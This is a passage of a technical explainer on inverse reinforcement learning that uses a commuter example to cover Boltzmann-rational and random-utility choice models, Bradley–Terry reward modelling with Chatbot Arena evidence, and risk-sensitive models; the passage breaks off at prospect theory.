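# Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour: Boltzmann-rational and risk-sensitive models of choice and the limits of identification

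## What does it take to infer what someone wants from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person, animal or machine wants from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical value, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the observer instead starts with the behaviour of a person or agent, called the demonstrator, and looks for the reward function behind it.

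Inferring what people want from what they do is much harder because they don't always do what is best by their own standards. They choose inconsistently, have feelings about risk, hold false beliefs and seldom plan far ahead. Anyone inferring goals from behaviour therefore has to decide how much of an action to attribute to the goal and how much to the way the person got from the goal to the action.

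### A commuter and four explanations

A commuter can get to work by train or by car. The train always takes 40 minutes. The car takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes, in a traffic jam, with probability 0.2, an average of 42 minutes. She takes the car on 70% of mornings.

She may enjoy driving, enough to give up two minutes a day for it. She may like a gamble, since on four mornings in five the car saves her ten minutes. She may underestimate traffic jams: if a jam has probability q, the car takes 30 + 60q minutes on average, so anyone who believes that q is below one in six will think the car faster. Or she may simply choose badly, perhaps out of a habit that she formed before the train line opened. (Random carelessness is not enough here. Someone who wanted only to save time, knew the odds and slipped now and then would still take the train more often than not.)

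The difference matters because a woman who enjoys driving needs no help with her commute, while one who underestimates jams could use a traffic report.

### The morning as a decision problem

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The commuter starts in the state "home" and has two actions, car and train. The train always leads to "at work after 40 minutes", and the car leads to "at work after 30 minutes" or "at work after 90 minutes" with the probabilities above. If she cares only about time, her reward for a trip is minus its length in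 minutes.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. It doesn't affect her choice on a single morning, but it would matter if she were deciding whether to buy a car, which costs money now and saves minutes for years.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Hers is π(car | home) = 0.7 and π(train | home) = 0.3. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that she can expect if she takes action a in state s:

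Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from that state onward. If all later choices are optimal, this gives the optimal action value, Q\*. If reward depends only on time, Q\*(home, train) = −40 and Q\*(home, car) = −42, so the train is the better action.

Regret is the reward someone loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. The commuter's policy earns 0.7 × (−42) + 0.3 × (−40) = −41.4 on average, and the best policy earns −40, so her regret is 1.4 minutes a morning. But that figure depends on the reward function. If driving gives her pleasure worth five minutes of travel, the car is worth −37, and any mistakes she makes are on the mornings she takes the train.

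Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between R and π the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything about the demonstrator's rationality, irrationality and biases. If a woman wrongly believes that traffic jams happen one morning in ten, her planner uses the wrong transition probabilities. If she acts mostly out of habit, her planner hardly responds to the reward. A taste for gambling is harder to place, because it could be one of the things she wants or an error she makes in pursuing them.

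### Why Bayes' rule needs a planner

An observer who is unsure about R can start with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and update on what the demonstrator does. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

where ∝ means "proportional to". In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this formula. The prior P(R) is where the observer puts general knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest, for instance, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably carry no reward, and one with peaks at the high and low ends when the task has a few goal states. For the commuter, a sensible prior would give little weight to the idea that a drive is worth fifty minutes of her time.

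The other factor, the likelihood P(behaviour | R), is how probable her behaviour would be if R were her reward function. It is difficult to specify because a reward function alone doesn't determine how probable any behaviour is. That also depends on the planner that turns the reward function into choices.

The inference depends heavily on what the observer assumes about the commuter. The observer compares two candidate reward functions, one that counts only time and one that adds a pleasure in driving worth five minutes, after seeing her drive on seven mornings and take the train on three. Suppose first that the observer assumes she knows the odds and takes the better option seven times in ten. If she cares only about time, the train is the better option, and the sequence has probability 0.3⁷ × 0.7³. If she enjoys driving, the car is the better option, and the probability is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³.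 The ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1 in favour of enjoyment.

If the observer instead assumes she believes jams happen one morning in ten, the car looks better to her under both reward functions, because even without any pleasure in driving she expects 36 minutes by car and 40 by train. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the observer's opinion stays the same however many mornings are observed. If the observer keeps the original assumption about her beliefs but assumes a perverse planner that takes the worse option seven times in ten, the odds reverse to 30 to 1 against enjoyment.

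Armstrong and Mindermann put the point in a formula. If p stands for the planner, the likelihood of a policy is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior probability, and without P(p) it is undefined. Ramachandran and Amir fill the gap by assumption. Their demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time, so that each observed action contributes its own independent factor to the likelihood, and an action becomes exponentially more probable as its Q\* rises. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most current IRL algorithms assume either optimal choice or one of two noisy versions of it.

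### Why infer a reward at all?

An observer who wanted only to predict next Tuesday's commute could copy the policy, which is to drive with probability 0.7, without inferring any goals. Copying stops working when circumstances change. Suppose the city rebuilds the road so that the drive takes exactly 42 minutes every day, the same as the old average. A woman who drove because she likes a gamble now takes the train, since the drive time no longer varies. So does one who used to underestimate jams, once she knows how long the new drive takes. A woman who enjoys driving enough to give up more than two minutes for it keeps driving, as does one who drives out of habit. The observer can't tell from the old figure of 70% which of these will happen. Ramachandran and Amir similarly argue that the reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, because one can compute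 a new policy from it when the environment changes.

Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past data can't show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results are predictions from a fitted model, so their accuracy depends on how accurately the preferences were inferred.

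The largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery (Barnes et al., 2024). Recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16–24%.

Inferring the demonstrator's goal also makes it possible to do better than she does. If the commuter wants only to save time, a perfect copy of her wastes the same 1.4 minutes each morning that she does. A machine that used her reward function would put her on the train every day.

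An assistant is in roughly that position. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes assistance as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't initially know.

How much harm a wrong reward function does depends on which of these uses the observer has in mind. It may do very little harm in imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Skalse and Abate accept that a wrong reward can suffice for imitation, but they regard an accurate one as crucial when the purpose is to understand what the demonstrator wants.

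Suppose the commuter cares only about time and underestimates jams, but an assistant wrongly concludes that she enjoys driving. It books the car every morning, which raises her regret from 1.4 minutes to 2, so she would have done better without its help. If the assistant also plans her weekends on the assumption that she loves driving, it extends the mistake to choices it has never seen her make.

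### Where the question came from

Economists asked this question long before computer scientists did. The theory of revealed preference is a way to infer a person's preferences from the options she picks, and Skalse and Abate treat IRL as related to it. Rawat and Rust trace the modern statistical version to McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended in 1987 to sequences of choices over time. In these models people choose what is best for them, and their behaviour looks random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. On this reading, the commuter's train trips needn't be mistakes, since there may have been a reason the observer didn't see, such as snow.

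In computer science the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ramachandran and Amir report that he defined the task as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. This definition assumes that the agent plans optimally. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) kept that assumption and gave the first algorithms for the problem. They found that many reward functions typically make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere always does), and they proposed choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

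Researchers soon began to allow for imperfect demonstrators. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Ratliff and colleagues (2006) with the first explicit treatment, which allowed the observed policy to be somewhat worse than the best one. A year later, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best-fitting reward function with a probability distribution over many, and no longer required the expert to be infallible. Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists have since arrived at closely related mathematics, though economists mostly want to predict the effects of policy changes and computer scientists mostly want to train machines.

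### How the inference goes wrong

Even with the right planner, an observer may be unable to identify the reward. Suppose the commuter does know the odds and takes the better option seven times in ten. Then any pleasure in driving worth more than two minutes fits her behaviour equally well. It could be worth three minutes or fifty, and watching more mornings of the same kind won't show which is right. The reward function is only partially identifiable, so even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set. This may not matter while the choice stays the same, since the car is the better option under every reward function in the set. But if a new train does the trip in 20 minutes, she should switch if she values the drive at three minutes and keep driving if she values it at fifty.

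Inference is harder when the observer doesn't know the planner either and must infer it along with the reward. A commuter who enjoys driving and knows the odds of a jam can have the same policy as one who cares only about time and thinks jams are rare. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy, and many different pairs are compatible with the same policy. They contrast this ambiguity with two more familiar kinds. One arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so it is harmless. The other disappears if the observer can watch an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. Ambiguity about the planner can remain even then, because for any reward function some planner yields the observed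 policy.

In practice, most observers avoid that problem by committing to a planner in advance. That planner may be wrong, which is called misspecification. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this with two functions from rewards to policies, where the observer assumes that f produced the behaviour when g did. Suppose the commuter cares only about time and believes that jams happen one morning in ten, while the observer assumes that she knows the true odds. After 100 mornings, 70 of them by car, an observer who began with even odds will favour the hypothesis that she takes a pleasure in driving worth five minutes over the hypothesis that she takes none by (7/3)⁴⁰ to 1, or about 500 trillion to one. She takes no such pleasure, and more data have only made the observer more confident that she does.

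Better psychology can shrink the gap between f and g, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will close it. Doing so would take a complete account of how preferences turn into behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They ask instead how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes too inaccurate.

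## What does the Boltzmann-rational model of choice assume?

An observer needs a rule for how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices, and the usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model. It assumes that people tend to pick the better option and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In state s, the probability of action a is

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every available action a′. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Machine-learning researchers also call the formula softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

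With two options the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

log( π(car) / π(train) ) = β × ( Q(car) − Q(train) )

The commuter's odds of choosing the car are 70 to 30, so β times the difference in value must be ln(70/30), or about 0.847. If she cared only about minutes, the difference would be −2 and β would have to be −0.42, meaning that she prefers the worse option. The model allows no negative β, so an observer using it must conclude that the car is worth more to her than the train. If she gets a pleasure from driving worth five minutes, the difference is 3 and β is about 0.28 per minute. If the pleasure is worth fifty minutes, β is about 0.018 per minute and the model fits equally well, because her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value.

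The formula depends only on differences in value, so two minutes matter as much between trips of 160 and 162 minutes as between trips of 40 and 42. It is doubtful that people choose this way.

### Choices that come in sequence

When an action affects later choices, its value depends on how well the demonstrator will make those choices. The simplest version of the model uses the optimal action value Q\*, as Ramachandran and Amir do. In this version, the demonstrator plans as if all her later choices will be optimal, even though she will still make mistakes.

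Another version, maximum causal entropy, builds the noise into the plan. It replaces the value of the best action with a smoothed maximum:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This is the soft Bellman equation, which approaches the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), as β grows. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a different recursion, in which V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the demonstrator is to take each action.

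Suppose a road leads to a fork, from which one route takes 40 minutes and the other 60, and let β be 0.1 per minute. At the fork, a driver takes the faster route 88% of the time under all of these models, but the value of reaching the fork differs. With Q\* it is −40. With Chan and colleagues' average it is −42.4, because the driver expects to take the slow route now and then. With the soft Bellman equation it is −38.7, which is better than the fast route alone. This makes sense if the driver sometimes has a good reason to take the slow route, but looks odd if taking it is a mistake.

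Another version applies the exponential to whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the form common in robotics, where a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If nothing in the environment is random and later rewards count in full, this form gives the same behaviour as the soft Bellman equation. In a random environment, the natural extension multiplies the exponential by the probability of the chance events along the way, which makes the modelled demonstrator far too optimistic.

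The commuter has three possible trajectories. Suppose that she cares only about time and that β is 0.107 per minute.

| Trajectory | Chance, given her choice | Total reward | Weight relative to the train | Predicted share of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 40 minutes | 1 | −40 | 1 | 30% |
| Car, clear road, 30 minutes | 0.8 | −30 | 2.33 | 70% |
| Car, jam, 90 minutes | 0.2 | −90 | 0.001 | 0.03% |

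A commuter with no pleasure in driving now takes the car on 70% of mornings, although with the same reward β had to be negative when the formula applied to her actions. The difference arises because weighting trajectories makes good luck more probable as well as good choices. Under this model, only about one drive in 2,500 ends in a jam, against one in five in reality, even though she can choose only whether to drive.

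Chan and colleagues simulate an optimist by multiplying transition probabilities by the same kind of exponential. An observer who weights whole trajectories in a random environment unintentionally assumes that the demonstrator is such an optimist. Maximum causal entropy avoids this assumption because the soft Bellman equation takes an ordinary average over what happens next and applies the exponential only to the demonstrator's actions.

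### Where the formula comes from

The oldest derivation rests on Luce's choice axiom of 1959. Under this axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the commuter favours the car over the train by 7 to 3, those odds stay the same when she can also take a bicycle. We can assign the train a strength of 1 and every other option a strength equal to its odds of being chosen over the train. The probability of choosing an option is then its strength divided by the total strength of all available options.

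The Boltzmann formula follows if we also assume that strength is the exponential of β times reward. Any positive number can be written as an exponential, so this assumption adds no restriction as long as reward has no units of its own. If reward is measured in minutes, however, each extra minute must multiply the odds of choosing an option by the same factor.

Economists start instead from random utility, the approach of McFadden and Rust. Each morning the car has the value Q(car) + ε(car) and the train has the value Q(train) + ε(train). The commuter sees both ε terms, called shocks, and picks the option with the larger total, but the observer sees neither shock. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (also called type 1 extreme value), shifted to have an average of zero. Before the shift, the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

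If the car's total this morning is x, the train's total falls below it with probability exp(−exp(−β(x − Q(train)))), apart from the same shift. Averaging over all values of x gives exactly the Boltzmann probability for the car. With more options, multiplying several such terms adds their inner exponentials and produces the sum in the formula's denominator. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, also proves that the average value of the best option, including its shock, is the smoothed maximum in the soft Bellman equation. The fork was therefore worth more than its faster route, because on some mornings the shocks make the slower route the better option.

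Modellers assume the Gumbel distribution mainly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive, but explain that normally distributed shocks, the obvious alternative, yield no such formula and need much more computation.

The usual derivation in machine learning uses entropy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Rawat and Rust trace the approach to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. Suppose a demonstrator maximises her expected value plus 1/β times the entropy of her policy. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

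Q(a) − (1/β)(log π(a) + 1) = constant

so log π(a) equals βQ(a) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula again. The entropy term can stand for a taste for variety. It can also stand for caution on the observer's part, because of all the policies that earn a given average reward, the Boltzmann one is the most random and so adds the least to what the observer knows.

The formula also follows if thinking takes effort. Rawat and Rust describe a 2015 model by Matejka and McKay in which a person first decides how much to learn about the options, with a penalty for learning measured by entropy, and then chooses. The best strategy produces Boltzmann probabilities, though the argument covers only a single choice. Extending it to a sequence of choices would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

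Ortega and Braun's version begins with a default policy π₀ and charges the person for departing from it. The result is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βQ(a))

The plain Boltzmann formula is the special case in which the default gives every option the same probability. If the commuter's default is to drive on 80% of mornings, a β of 0.27 gives the observed 70% even if she gets no pleasure from driving. In that case she cares only about time, and her choices partly correct for her habit of driving. An observer who leaves out the default would mistake that habit for enjoyment of driving.

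### Reasons the observer can't see, or mistakes?

These derivations imply different explanations for why the commuter takes the train on 30% of mornings. Econometricians assume she has a good reason that the observer can't see, while IRL researchers usually treat those choices as errors. Chan and colleagues simulate Boltzmann choice as one kind of irrationality, alongside optimism and short-sightedness. They count a person as irrational if, for at least some reward functions, her policy earns less than the best one.

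Kang proves that, given the same reward function, Gumbel shocks and an entropy bonus of matching size produce the same action values and the same policy. Both therefore give the same probability to any record of states and actions, so an observer can't tell from behaviour which one produced it.

The two readings still lead to different advice. Suppose her pleasure in driving is worth five minutes, so that the car is worth −37 and the train −40. If the train mornings are mistakes, she loses three minutes on each, and her regret averages 0.9 minutes a morning. An assistant that books the car every day prevents that loss. If she has reasons that the observer can't see, she picks whichever option is better that day, so her regret is zero. Her mornings are then worth −35.7 on average, compared with −37 if she took the car every day, so the same assistant would leave her about 1.3 minutes a morning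 worse off.

Real commuters presumably make mistakes and also have reasons that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' random-utility reading because, they argue, it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of her own policy. That is a fair objection to treating entropy as a motive, but it doesn't show that people make no mistakes. An observer who relies entirely on random utility can never identify a choice as a mistake.

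A good fit also doesn't support the model, at least in a single unchanging situation. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be fitted by some reward function. One such reward is log π(a | s), with β equal to 1. For the commuter, this gives −0.36 for the car and −1.20 for the train, which reproduces her behaviour perfectly but explains nothing about it. Testing the model requires keeping the rewards fixed and changing the options.

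### A second train

Suppose a rival company starts running trains from the same platform, with the same 40-minute journey and only the colour of the trains different. Luce's axiom keeps the odds of the car against each train at 7 to 3, so the car's share falls from 70% to 7/13, or 54%. With ten train companies in total, it would fall to 19%. But nothing about driving has changed, so she probably still drives on 70% of mornings and splits the rest between the trains.

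*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to Debreu, who made it in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus, which is now the better-known version.

In random utility terms, the error arises because the formula requires independent shocks, but snow makes both trains more attractive at once. Economists often handle this with the nested logit, a model that groups similar options and lets those in the same group share part of their shocks.

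The error also affects the inferred reward. Suppose she does drive on 70% of mornings and takes each train on 15%. An observer who applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.28 infers that the car is worth 5.5 minutes more than a train, up from three. Her inferred pleasure in driving therefore rises from five minutes to about seven and a half, although the only change was the painting of a train.

The problem comes up constantly in robotics, because an arm's possible movements form a continuum and nearly every path has many close neighbours. It also arises with ordinary roads. If a driver can go north to a choice of two bridges or south to a single one, and all three routes are equally fast, the model predicts that she goes north two times in three if it uses the soft Bellman equation, and half the time if it uses Q\*.

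Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction that divides the weight of each trajectory by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, itself included:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ similarity(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, and the sum runs over every alternative ξ′ (for a continuous space it becomes an integral). Similarity depends on features of the trajectories, such as their distance from an obstacle, and decreases smoothly as the features diverge. In the commuter's case, each of two identical trains has a total similarity of 2, so each gets half its former weight and the car's probability stays at 70%.

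To test the correction, they asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% go left, and the corrected formula predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one, though with 37 people a moderate error in the corrected formula could easily have gone unnoticed. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither formula predicted.

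The correction affects inference as well as prediction. When a demonstrated path has many close neighbours, the Boltzmann formula gives it a low probability under any reward, so the observer learns too little from it. The observer learns too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues inferred rewards better when they used the formula, corrected or plain, that the simulated people followed.

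A trial with a robot arm and twelve human teachers gave mixed results. With one demonstration at a time, the correction made the inferred reward depend less on which alternative paths the program sampled, at least in one of the three tasks and for smaller samples. With all twelve demonstrations pooled, it did worse than the plain formula. The trial could compare only the methods' consistency, because there was no true reward against which to measure their accuracy.

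### The same mistake twenty times

Methods based on the Boltzmann formula normally multiply the probabilities of separate choices, which treats the noise in each choice as independent. Suppose the commuter cares only about travel time and mistakenly decided last autumn that the car was faster. She has driven twenty mornings in a row without reconsidering.

If β is 0.42 per minute, a commuter who cares only about time takes the car with probability 0.3, while one who also enjoys driving as much as saving five minutes takes it with probability 0.78. Seeing her drive one morning is therefore 2.6 times as likely if she enjoys driving. Because she made only one decision, the likelihood ratio for all twenty drives is still 2.6 to 1. An observer who treated them as twenty separate decisions would overstate it as about 200 million to 1.

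Random utility has the same problem. She may have a reason that the observer can't see and that lasts all winter, such as dropping off a child on the way. Rawat and Rust describe the assumption that shocks are independent over time as another restriction that researchers accept to make computation easier. Some methods let shocks persist, but they are burdensome.

Raising or lowering β doesn't help the model explain a mistake that a demonstrator repeats every morning, because β governs how widely her choices scatter and these choices don't scatter at all. In the Boltzmann model, if she reliably picks one option, she must value it more than the alternatives.

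### Comparing chatbot answers

For two options, the Boltzmann formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank chess players and sports teams. Each option i has a score sᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are sᵢ − sⱼ.

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann-rational model to learn what people want from a chatbot. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the differences between scores match the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In effect, the developers are inferring a reward function from noisy choices, with the raters as demonstrators and β absorbed into the scores.

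The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the log-odds of winning add across comparisons. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. The best public test of this prediction comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on eight datasets: seven games, from chess to tennis, and the Arena votes. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, extra information shouldn't improve on the scores. It did in all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for the Arena, so the model is false. Even so, simple ratings based on it predicted Arena votes about as well as more flexible systems. Their average error was 0.6607, compared with 0.6619 for a method that tracked every pair of language models separately and 0.693 for guessing 50%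 every time.

Using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models, Bakshi and colleagues found that it fails for near-copies, such as two versions of one model. (Tang and colleagues also had 129 models, so the two sets of votes probably overlap heavily.) When options share most of their shocks, the shared part cancels in a direct comparison, so the better option should win more reliably. Similarly, if the commuter were offered a 40-minute train and a 42-minute train from the same platform, she would almost always take the faster one, but with β = 0.28 the Boltzmann formula gives a 36% probability that she takes the slower one.

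The votes supported this. The log-odds between two versions of a model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry scores imply, relative to unrelated models. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

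The effect for versions drops to 1.21 if the analysis includes all the ties, and newer data from 2025 show a weaker effect in the same direction. Correcting for the effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, so the leaderboard is a more reliable guide to which model people prefer than to how much they prefer it.

Bakshi and colleagues note that this doesn't show the same failure in reward models. The Arena gives a language model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores a single answer to a single prompt. They suspect reward models have a similar problem, because the training data mix pairs of answers from the same language model with pairs from different models, but they haven't tested this.

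Circular preferences would be a more basic failure, because no set of scores can represent them. The Bradley–Terry model implies that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) calls this one of the least restrictive forms of consistency. Toyoda points out that failing to find violations doesn't establish consistency, and offers a test that could, though it has so far been tried only on simulated data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that, in a selection of Arena models, GPT-4 beat every rival more than half the time but the win rates as a whole didn't fit a single ordering. Some of the misfit could be chance, because win rates near 50% can easily fall on the wrong side in a finite sample.

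Differences between raters may be a bigger problem. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about choices that depend on something the observer doesn't see, such as who is choosing. If the training pairs are drawn uniformly at random, Bradley–Terry scores then rank options by Borda count, which is how often an option wins on average. This ranking can differ from their ranking by average value.

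The option the commuter picks most often may not be the one worth most to her on average. Suppose the car is worth one minute more to her than the train on 70% of mornings, and the train is worth twenty minutes more on the other 30%, when the roads are icy. She drives on 70% of mornings, so the car gets the higher score. But the train is worth 5.3 minutes more on average, and if she had to commit to one of them for the whole year, she should choose the train. Under the Boltzmann formula, we could infer how much more she values an option from how often she picks it. That inference fails here because the shocks are lopsided and nothing like a Gumbel distribution.

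The same problem arises when choices vary between raters rather than between mornings. A majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one, and the scores won't show it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues proved that comparisons of two answers at a time, however many are collected, can't reveal the mixture of preferences among raters, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

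## How are people who care about risk modelled?

The Boltzmann formula takes a value for each option, and most IRL methods use the average outcome as the value of an uncertain option. Risk-sensitive models replace the average with another summary of the possible outcomes. Under these models, a commuter who cares only about minutes can still prefer the car.

An easy way to compare these models is to calculate the certainty equivalent, the length of a perfectly predictable trip that she would find as good as the drive. For someone indifferent to risk, it is 42 minutes. If it is below 40 minutes, she prefers the car.

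### Curved utility

Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern put on a firm footing in 1944, still takes an average, but of a transformed reward:

value = E[u(R)]

Here R is the total reward and u is an increasing function. If u flattens as reward rises, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, so the person avoids risk; if u steepens, she seeks it. Suppose the commuter's utility for a trip of t minutes is −√t, so each extra minute bothers her less than the one before. The drive is worth −(0.8√30 + 0.2√90) = −6.28, the same as a certain trip of 39.4 minutes (its certainty equivalent), and she prefers the car. If her utility is −t², each extra minute bothers her more than the one before, and the certainty equivalent is 48.4 minutes.

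Expected utility theory has trouble describing how people treat both moderate and large gambles. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites a theorem by Rabin that, under this theory, slight aversion to moderate gambles implies unrealistic aversion to large ones. For example, if utility is exponential, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $800 or winning any sum.

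### The entropic risk measure

Exponential utility is popular anyway, because it is easy to work with and has only one parameter. Converted back into units of reward, it gives the entropic risk measure:

value = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

The person seeks risk if λ is positive and avoids it if λ is negative. When λ is near zero, the formula is approximately the average reward plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward.

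With λ = 0.05 per minute, the expectation for the drive is 0.8e^(−1.5) + 0.2e^(−4.5), or about 0.181. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 0.05 gives −34.2, so the commuter values the drive as if it took 34.2 minutes for certain. That is 5.8 minutes better than the train, so a Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.146 would drive on 70% of mornings. With λ = −0.05, the certainty equivalent would be 61.4 minutes.

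A λ of 0.05 fits her commute, but nearly all of the 0.181 comes from the clear mornings, so the length of a jam hardly matters. This λ implies that she would prefer the car even if jams lasted forever, as long as the road was clear more than 61% of the time, which is hard to believe.

Applying the Boltzmann formula to whole trajectories implies an optimist who is a risk-seeker of this kind. The formula gives the car a total weight of E[exp(βR)], the same as if the commuter were an entropic risk-seeker with λ = β.

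### Sets of distorted probabilities

A different approach leaves the outcomes alone and changes the probabilities. It usually works with costs, so let Z be the uncertain length of the trip and ρ(Z) the person's assessment of it. Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a sensible assessment should satisfy four axioms:

- If Z is never longer than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Adding a certain ten minutes to the trip adds ten to ρ.
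- Doubling every possible length doubles ρ.
- ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so spreading a risk never makes it worse.

A ρ that satisfies them is a coherent risk measure. (The entropic measure breaks the rule about doubling.) When the number of outcomes is finite, every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

where P is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, known as the risk envelope. The person considers every distribution in the set and judges the option by the one that makes it look worst. If P contains only the true probabilities, she is indifferent to risk. If it contains every distribution, she considers only the worst outcome.

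The best-known example is conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the commuter's mornings is the 20% with jams plus another 30% with clear roads, so the average drive is (0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 30)/0.5 = 54 minutes. This is equivalent to letting the probability of a jam rise as high as 0.2/α, or 0.4, which also gives an average of 30 + 60 × 0.4 = 54 minutes.

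The set of distributions can also represent doubt about the odds, which no utility function can. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with Ellsberg's paradox of 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Offered $10 for drawing red, most people choose the first urn. Offered $10 for drawing black, they choose it again, so they can't simply believe that the second urn holds fewer red balls than black. But if they think its share of red could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and judge each bet by its worst case, both choices make sense.

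This model fits the commuter less well. With two outcomes, only the highest jam probability in her set matters, and she prefers the car to the train only if that probability is below one in six. The true probability is one in five, so her set must exclude it. A coherent risk measure can therefore represent her taste for gambling only as a set of over-optimistic odds. That looks the same as a false belief about jams, which might also explain why she drives.

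### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory from experiments in which people chose between gambles. It measures each outcome y as a gain or a loss from a reference point y₀. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual value function:

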